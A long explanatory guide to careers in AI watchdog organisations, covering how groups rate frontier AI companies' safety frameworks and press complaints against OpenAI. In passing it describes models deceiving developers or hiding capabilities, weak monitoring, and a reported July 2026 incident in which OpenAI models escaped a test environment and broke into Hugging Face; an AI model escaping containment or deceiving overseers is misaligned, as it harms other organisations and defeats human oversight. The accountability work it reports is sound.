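# Careers in AI lab watchdog and corporate accountability organisations

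## What AI watchdog organisations are and who works in them

An AI watchdog is an organisation, or sometimes a single person, that checks how AI companies behave and publishes the findings, working outside both those companies and government. Watchdogs focus mostly on frontier AI companies, often called labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some watchdogs publish scorecards, which rate several companies against the same criteria. Others investigate one company at a time, file complaints with officials, or run corporate campaigns, which put organised public pressure on a named company to adopt or keep a specific policy. Four cases cover most of the range. AI Lab Watch is a one-man website, The Midas Project and SaferAI are specialist nonprofits, and the Tech Oversight Project is a Washington pressure group that also fights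 Apple and Amazon.

### Promises without an inspector

Watchdogs get most of what they check from two kinds of company document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A system card (or model card) is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anyone with patience and some technical knowledge can compare the two documents, without special access, and ask whether the company did what it said it would do.

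Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities). On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, according to AGORA's copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

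Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

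The commitments include few provisions for checking whether companies comply. Each company would handle accountability through internal governance and assign its own roles and resources. The companies promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as academics and civil society took part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks. The commitments name no inspector and set no penalty, and they let a company change its approach if it publicly explains why.

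There was already reason to doubt the commitments when they were made. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the French deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more companies had joined by then. METR counted four newcomers, and in 2025 it counted twelve companies with a published policy.

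Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, made the general case for outside pressure when he launched it. In the launch post The Midas Project treats AI risk as partly a market failure. Competition pushes even the most safety-minded companies to hurry, while consumers, who broadly want the industry to slow down, have no easy way to express that through what they buy. The usual remedy is regulation, and Johnston said he found it the most promising one, but it was coming too slowly and nobody yet knew which guardrails to require. His model for the meantime was the campaign against battery cages. Animal welfare groups threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' basic expectations, and virtually all US food companies committed to going cage-free. (A footnote to the post concedes that how far the companies will keep those commitments is an open question. That is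 the Seoul problem over again, with eggs.)

Modest regulation has arrived in one state, California. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes what the law, SB 53, requires. Since January 2026, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they comply. The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts.

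The company still writes the framework. Johnston, quoted by Nolan, summarises the law as requiring a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it"; the company can change the plan when it likes, as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it. SB 53 therefore does not settle whether a plan is any good. Before 2026, a watchdog that showed a company had departed from its own framework could generate bad publicity at most. Now such a complaint amounts to an allegation of lawbreaking. The Midas Project made the first prominent one, against OpenAI, in February 2026. OpenAI denies it, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

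### The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Tech Oversight Project

Johnston came to AI from animal advocacy. His profile on the charity funding site Manifund lists earlier roles at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute. He started The Midas Project in early 2024, and its first major campaign called on Cognition, a startup that makes an autonomous coding agent, to publish a safety policy. The Midas Project is now a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt US charity, and describes itself as a watchdog rather than a campaign group.

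The Midas Project's output has widened too. It lists the Seoul Tracker, which tracks the 2024 commitments company by company, and The OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership. It also lists an open letter to OpenAI, with seven questions about the company's restructuring and more than 10,000 signatures, and Model Republic, a newsletter of investigations and analysis.

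The group does not give a staff number on its home page, but says that most people who take part in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Its press release on the Seoul findings carries a San Francisco dateline, but an advertisement from late 2025, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Program Manager*, offered full-time work from anywhere in the world at "a watchdog organization in growth mode". The job involved contributing to investigations, writing blog posts, managing volunteers and maintaining relations with allied groups. This range of duties suggests a generalist role on a small team, which may not have an office.

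A reader of the launch post complained that the website did not show who was behind the project, and that it might be run by a competitor of the company it was targeting. Johnston answered that campaigning nonprofits commonly have no team page, that public filings would show the project's leadership and funding anyway, and that contributors needed some privacy because the work could "make some powerful enemies". Another reader objected that his examples were large, long-established organisations, while a new one still has to earn credibility.

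Both sides had a point. A group that demands openness from companies can't easily justify secrecy about itself, and a tax filing is a poor substitute for a list of names. But the worry about enemies was reasonable. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) wrote that an anonymous Twitter account had begun targeting him personally with AI-generated posts. He blames the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political fund that can raise and spend without limit) whose main backers, he says, are OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

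SaferAI is a nonprofit in France founded by Siméon Campos, who had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, an organisation that trains people in responsible AI. SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025) listed him as SaferAI's chief executive in April 2025. OECD's *Siméon Campos* now lists him as founder and board member, and the managing director is Henry Papadatos. SaferAI is best known for rating how well AI developers manage risk. Papadatos led that work, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports, according to OECD's *Henry Papadatos*.

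Much of SaferAI's other work looks more like standards work than scrutiny. Campos serves as a technical expert in international and European standards bodies, and Papadatos has taken part in work on the EU's AI Act. The staff's backgrounds reflect this. A Manifund description written while Campos was still in charge lists a head of policy, Chloé Touzet, with an Oxford doctorate and five years as a researcher at the OECD, and a head of standards, James Gealy, who had been an engineer in the aviation industry. A former head of EU government affairs at Microsoft advised the team. According to the same description, the team's weakness was that many members, including Campos, were junior, and the experienced ones had mostly gained their experience in neighbouring fields.

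Unlike the other groups, the Tech Oversight Project works on AI as only one of several issues. Its *About Us* page names Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as the companies it says have too much power, and lists antitrust, online safety and privacy alongside AI as areas where it wants legislation. The nonprofit tries to influence Washington and the state legislatures through research, rapid response and what it calls "aggressive media tactics". The only person named on the page is its executive director, Sacha Haworth. She previously worked for the Democratic Party's congressional campaign organisation, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups.

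Its AI work has so far been closely tied to The Midas Project's. The two groups released The OpenAI Files together on 18 June 2025. In its press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), The Tech Oversight Project argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would weaken its legal obligations. In May 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) attacked the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future for paying social media influencers without disclosing it, and cited Midas research in the same statement. Unlike the other groups, it mainly offers jobseekers political communications work, and someone who joins to work on AI full time could be assigned to other issues, such as app stores.

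### AI Lab Watch, 2024 to 2025

AI Lab Watch was Zach Stein-Perlman's project and never became an organisation. Stein-Perlman, who had been writing about AI governance for more than a year, announced it on 30 April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He had listed things that frontier labs could do to improve safety, then judged several labs by whether they were doing them. He wrote that the project was unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", though Michael Keenan had done most of the web development.

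He was looking for advice, collaborators and an existing organisation that would take the project in. He said he would decide, based on the response, whether to keep spending most of his time on the project or mostly drop it.

A reader asked what the project was for, assuming that it was a way to put public pressure on the labs. Stein-Perlman's reply was frank. The original goal had involved getting attention. Some weeks before the launch he had realised that he was not on track to get it, and he had gone ahead without a sharp goal, largely to find out whether to continue. Other readers urged him to make a simpler version that people would pass around, like the scorecards that an Australian animal group circulates before elections. He thought that would be costly, imperfect and full of trade-offs even if he could do it, and he expected somebody else to fill the niche soon. (One reader could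 not tell whether this was inside information or wishful thinking.)

He continued this work for about sixteen months. The scorecard grew to cover seven companies, and he also wrote posts on narrower subjects. One, in June 2025, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. Another, in May 2024, questioned whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold some power over the company's board, had any real power. That post received 134 votes on the Forum, compared with 128 for the site's launch. The newsletter reached 20 issues, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, and the last, on the companies' policy lobbying, came out in September 2025.

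The site also stopped that month. Stein-Perlman put a notice on the home page that he was no longer maintaining it and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there or on his Forum profile, where he now describes himself as "Researching donation opportunities". His posts from the following months are about the career costs of political donations and how to handle donations at tax time. He may have found something he thought more useful to do, and he did not connect his decision to the early trouble with attention or the search for a home in either place.

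### Who else examines the companies

People move between watchdog work and several related occupations. These jobs differ in who gives workers access to information, who pays them and what they can force a company to do.

| | Who grants access | Who pays | What they can compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watchdog | Nobody; it works from public documents and insiders' accounts | Donors and foundations | Nothing |
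| Third-party evaluator | The company under examination | Grants, or in some cases the company | Nothing |
| Think tank | Mostly nobody | Foundations, governments, sometimes companies | Nothing |
| Journalist | Sources, including company press offices | A news outlet | Nothing |
| Regulator | The law | Taxpayers | Documents, answers and penalties |

A third-party evaluator is an outside body, such as METR, that examines models or company claims using access the company has granted. It can see far more than a watchdog can, but the company helps set the terms. A watchdog lacks that access but needs nobody's permission to publish. The Midas Project also protects its independence through its funding policy. Its fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, rules out direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders.

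Watchdogs are harder to separate from think tanks. Think tanks mostly study what the rules should be, while watchdogs check whether particular companies kept their word, and SaferAI does both. Watchdog work overlaps even more with journalism. For his Model Republic piece, Johnston ran all 94 articles on an anonymous news site through an AI detector and read the site's source code to work out how it operated, which is ordinary investigative reporting. But he also wrote it as the head of a group that campaigns against some of the people in the story, and readers should weigh the piece with that in mind.

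Regulators can compel a company to hand over information, but watchdogs cannot. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Even the voluntary Seoul text gives governments more access than the public. According to AGORA's copy, a company that withholds details from publication shares them with "trusted actors", a group that includes its home government but not, by default, nonprofit watchdogs.

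## How watchdogs rate companies, and what they cannot see

To make a scorecard, a watchdog decides what a careful AI company would do, looks for evidence that each company does it, and turns the findings into numbers or grades. Nearly all the evidence comes from documents the companies wrote themselves, so the method works well for assessing their promises but much less well for assessing what they do internally.

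### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

The most detailed example is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Six other companies that had made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published no framework to score.

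The team began with a list of 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is getting close to that limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards.
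- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

The team set the standard deliberately high, and expected low scores from a young industry.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they thought each one was.

They also had to decide which documents to count. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on anything a company had made public. The later study counts only the safety framework, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did once. Counting everything would also have favoured large companies, which publish more.

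A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and on all of them a statement worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI got 50% because it named a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for losing control of its own models. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

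One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal". The paper gives no statistic for agreement between raters, so readers cannot tell how much two people's scores would have differed if they had rated the same framework separately. It also does not describe a stage at which companies could comment on draft scores. The team did publish its reasoning for every score, with quotations and suggested improvements, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the exact sentence at issue. This commentary runs to more than 100,000 words on roughly 100 pages of company text.

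Scorecards also go out of date. xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks during the study, and the team rescored them. In its February 2025 version, xAI promised that outside red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) would test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, which the new version replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic issued a new framework in February 2026, too late for the study, so its score is for a framework it no longer uses.

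Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve companies got zero on one criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### Anthropic's 34%, worked through

The score at each level is a weighted average. In risk identification, for example, known risks count for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm) for 40%.

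On known risks, Anthropic got 50% for its coverage and 25% for explaining what it had left out. The two count equally, which makes 37.5%. It got nothing for unknown risks. Its risk modelling came to 28.5%, from three smaller items. So:

0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4%

The other three dimensions work the same way. The overall score is the plain average of the four, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

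Anthropic's highest score is for governance. Someone who cares more about tests and safeguards than about governance might give it 10% of the total and the other dimensions 30% each. The last column below shows the result of this weighting, calculated from the published dimension scores.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | Governance at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
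| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 22.2 |

OpenAI takes first place and G42 drops from third to fifth. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic once the weight on governance falls below about 19%. The general level of scores hardly changes, though. No company scored above 49% in any of the four dimensions, so no reweighting could raise a company's overall score to 50%.

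Small gaps also deserve little trust because the paper's figures don't quite agree with each other. The best-of-everyone score appears as 54%, 52% and 51% in different places, and G42's governance score appears as both 38% and 42%. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than either discrepancy.

G42's third place needs a caveat too, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The ranking may reflect good advice, or it may reflect SaferAI's bias towards its own work. Readers can at least check the reasoning behind the scores, which include 90% for a dedicated risk committee that no other company had and 90% for a promise of annual external audits.

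### Two other scorecards

Stein-Perlman's website asked a broader question: what is each company doing about extreme risks, whether or not its framework mentions it? The July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven categories:

- risk assessment (27% of the total)
- preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them (21%)
- boosting safety research (14%)
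- preventing misuse (12%)
- preparing for extreme security (12%)
- sharing information about risks (8%)
- planning (6%)

Stein-Perlman called the weights and individual scores "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When a reader of his post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

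The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, leaves the grading to a panel. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from whistleblowing policies to military work. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey so they could put their case before grading, and five answered.

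Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each only in the domains they knew. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades. No company got an overall grade above C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so here too outsiders cannot measure how far the graders agreed.

Five companies appear in all three scorecards. The number beside each letter grade is a grade point average, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

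| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | F (0.65) |

All three raters put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research, though its own panel did the grading.

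The disagreements are more informative. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put it 16 points below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. Google DeepMind does better where raters count research. It leads OpenAI at AI Lab Watch, but would be behind without the categories for safety research and planning. Readers who want to know which company is "safest" therefore have to decide first whether published research should count for more than firm commitments.

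### Stein-Perlman's reading of the 2025 evaluation reports

A scorecard covers many things in little depth. Watchdogs also do narrower work, checking whether one company's evidence supports one claim. Stein-Perlman did this for the leading companies' dangerous capability evaluations in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), and published a fuller analysis on a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis.

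His main complaint was that companies reported results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its threshold. But its model o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. It also ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises, although one of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them.

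His other complaint was about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor tools, or only one attempt, will underestimate it. Meta had concluded from low scores that its models posed little hacking risk. When other researchers reran the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests could not have shown that. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research task to allow for several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

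The clearest case involved RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the earlier Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR had already obtained 51% from 3.6 on the same subset. That 30-point difference between the two testers was ten times the difference Anthropic reported between the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, allowed that there might be a good reason for it, and said that the company should explain either way. His comparison shows that readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether the company had misjudged its model, though it does not prove that it had.

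Those models are now long out of date, and some of the complaints no longer apply. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing. Companies have made less progress on the missing explanations. The institute still asks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds, and it found that xAI had published no data on whether its models can do AI research.

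The problem extends well beyond the leading companies. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule checked 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face and in reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. Only 38% of all the claims, and 26% of the safety claims, were well supported.

### What public documents leave out

Outsiders know least about companies' security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI gave Microsoft 49% for security measures, while AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for security. The scores differ because SaferAI rated whether a company's framework describes security measures, while AI Lab Watch rated whether the company was preparing to hold off the world's most capable hackers. Amazon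 received SaferAI's highest score, 74%, partly for nearly three pages of description that name particular encryption standards. Neither of Microsoft's scores measures how hard it would be to steal one of its models.

Written policy can also differ from practice. SaferAI gave xAI 75%, a joint top score, for promising in its framework to tell the public about its risk assessments. Yet in July 2025 xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, even though it had already promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a thin framework will score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept that nobody can tell these cases apart without independent audits.

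Watchdogs that work from documents tend to list the most faults for the companies that disclose most. Stein-Perlman said in 2025 that he wrote hardly any criticism of xAI and Meta because there was so much less to write about. He thought this counted against xAI, because the reason was that it did less. Scorecards correct for this bias only if companies lose marks for not disclosing. They do on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, where Mistral AI, which had no published framework, came last with an F. SaferAI's study gives Mistral AI no score, which looks better in a headline than Cohere's 8%.

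A third-party evaluator can see evidence that watchdogs cannot find in a company's public reports. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

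### Whether scorecards reward paperwork, and whether companies respond

If raters score companies on their documents, a company can raise its score by hiring better writers. SaferAI's results give this objection some support. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, but also that a company can more easily publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out.

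Watchdogs respond that the documents matter in their own right. A framework exists partly so that outsiders can examine a company's plans before anything goes wrong, and a vague one doesn't let them do that, however good the company's private practices are. SB 53 strengthens this argument by attaching a fine of up to $1 million to each breach of a framework, since a regulator needs precise promises to enforce.

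This seems right about low scores. A framework that omits who can stop a release has a real fault. High scores would be harder to interpret because they might reflect only good drafting, but the top score is 34%, so this problem has hardly come up. The law may also discourage firm commitments, since a company's lawyers, worried about fines, have good reason to write "may" where SaferAI would like to see "will".

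Evidence that ratings change what companies do is thin. Stelling and colleagues say research suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite is about AI companies. One is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, presumably cited by mistake. SaferAI's rating of xAI rose from 0% in October 2024 to 18% the following summer, and Meta's rose from 14% to 22%. But in between, SaferAI changed its method and the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework passed. The ratings may have helped, but the scores would probably have risen anyway.

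Companies have backed away from their largest commitments while watchdogs were rating them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

Companies' clearest response to scorecards so far has been a modest one: they fill in the questionnaire. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, and called it a win for transparency. Five answered again in 2026, but not xAI, which had answered earlier surveys.

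## How watchdogs investigate, complain and campaign

A scorecard puts light pressure on many companies at once. The Midas Project usually picks one company and one failing instead, gathers the evidence and publishes it. Then it looks for someone who can make the company act, such as its customers, an attorney general or the tax authority. It first turned to customers but has since moved towards officials.

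### The corporate campaign model

Activists running a corporate campaign usually make their request in private first. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, they publicise its failing until holding out hurts it more than giving in would. As Johnston wrote in The Midas Project's launch post, animal welfare groups first got local restaurants to stop serving foie gras, and only later took on McDonald's over eggs from caged hens. He wanted to move from small targets to large ones faster than they had, because he thought AI left less time.

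Cognition made a coding agent, Devin, that could browse the web and write and run code without supervision. The Midas Project could find no safety policy from the company, and Cognition did not answer its emails. So the group launched a petition, asked supporters to share it, and gave volunteers who avoided social media a list of people to email and phone. It asked only that Cognition publish the kind of policy the leading labs already had. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, contrasted this request with the positions of activists who dismiss such policies as superficial and those who demand a worldwide halt to AI development. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. He conceded that public campaigns can go too far, and thought those against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had.

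One reader asked Johnston why he had chosen a company that built on other firms' models, when the worst dangers would come from the firms that trained them. He largely agreed, but a campaign against a very large company needs far more resources, and he wanted a target that was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this".

Another reader doubted that the method would work on AI companies at all. The reader argued that food campaigns seemed to work on companies that sell to the public, while Cognition sold to businesses, and that AI companies probably worried less about their public image than about losing staff or attracting regulation. Johnston cited a tracker of animal welfare pledges that listed 586 from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which sell only to other businesses, and the reader conceded that point. Johnston accepted the advice about staff and regulators,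 and the group's later work has followed it more closely than it has followed the launch post.

It is unclear whether the campaign influenced Cognition. Johnston had said that he would not stop until he won. He wrote on the group's fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, that he would consider winding down or changing strategy if there were no signs of clear impact. By mid-2025 the group's main target was OpenAI, which could easily ignore a petition.

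### The OpenAI Files and the open letter

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, with capped returns for investors. It planned to make that arm independent but dropped the idea in May 2025. Instead, it proposed making the arm a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) that the nonprofit would still control. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project thought the nonprofit would still give up too much.

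*The OpenAI Files*, released in June 2025, covers OpenAI's restructuring, transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, and the integrity of its chief executive, Sam Altman. One finding was that OpenAI planned to remove its cap on investors' profits, which it had once set at 100 times their stake.

The groups mostly collected what others had already found. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, lists lawsuits, press reports, social media posts and open letters among the sources, and notes that much of the material had already appeared in the media. The groups also held confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Such a collection saves a reporter or an official weeks of searching, but because it gathers "concerns", it is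 unlikely to give the company's side.

OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked it about the Files. That summer The Midas Project and Encode, a three-person AI policy nonprofit, helped organise the open letter about the restructuring. Johnston says OpenAI responded by sending the organisers legal demands.

The restructuring went ahead after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it with conditions in October 2025, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The nonprofit kept control and had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Still, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are not also on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' website, judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

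The Files deserve at most a small share of the credit for those conditions. OpenAI had made its largest concession the month before the Files appeared. A much wider group of critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, was also pressing California's attorney general.

### The complaint to the tax authority

In July 2025 The Midas Project took part of the same material to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A charity is exempt from tax only if it serves the public rather than its insiders, and the group alleged that OpenAI's directors stood to gain personally. According to TipRanks, a financial news site, Altman could make hundreds of millions of dollars or more from OpenAI's deals with companies he had invested in. The chairman, Bret Taylor, has a company that resells OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is an OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm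 owns data centres that gain value as demand for AI grows.

None of these ties breaks the rules by itself. A US charity may do business with a director's company if the terms are fair, so the case would depend on the contracts and board minutes. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly answered the specific allegations. No result is known, and one may never become public, because federal law bars the IRS from telling a complainant whether it has opened an examination.

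### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's attorney general

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*) that its own framework required. Unlike the safeguards that keep outsiders from misusing the model, these are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, or hides what it can do, while they use it heavily inside the company. If the allegation is true, OpenAI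 broke its own framework and therefore SB 53.

The critics read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they had misread it, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that the safeguards apply only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

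Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and answered, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, Nolan reported.

The critics have the better case on procedure. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, so OpenAI could easily have added the autonomy condition beforehand. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to judge, but OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It wrote in its system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking, and assumed the higher rating anyway, but it assumed the lower rating for autonomy when it lacked a definitive test. In the same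 document, OpenAI recommends the model for "long-running tasks", which may not amount to long-range autonomy but fits poorly with a claim that the model has none.

The Midas Project could not sue, because only the state attorney general can do so under SB 53. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. The break-in involved newer models, so it does not prove that he was right in February, but it does mean that OpenAI could no longer rely on the same defence.

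California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case does not concern the February release, so a win for the state would not settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier, simpler allegation, which The Midas Project made in September. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the new law. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but the system cards for all three contain no tiers.

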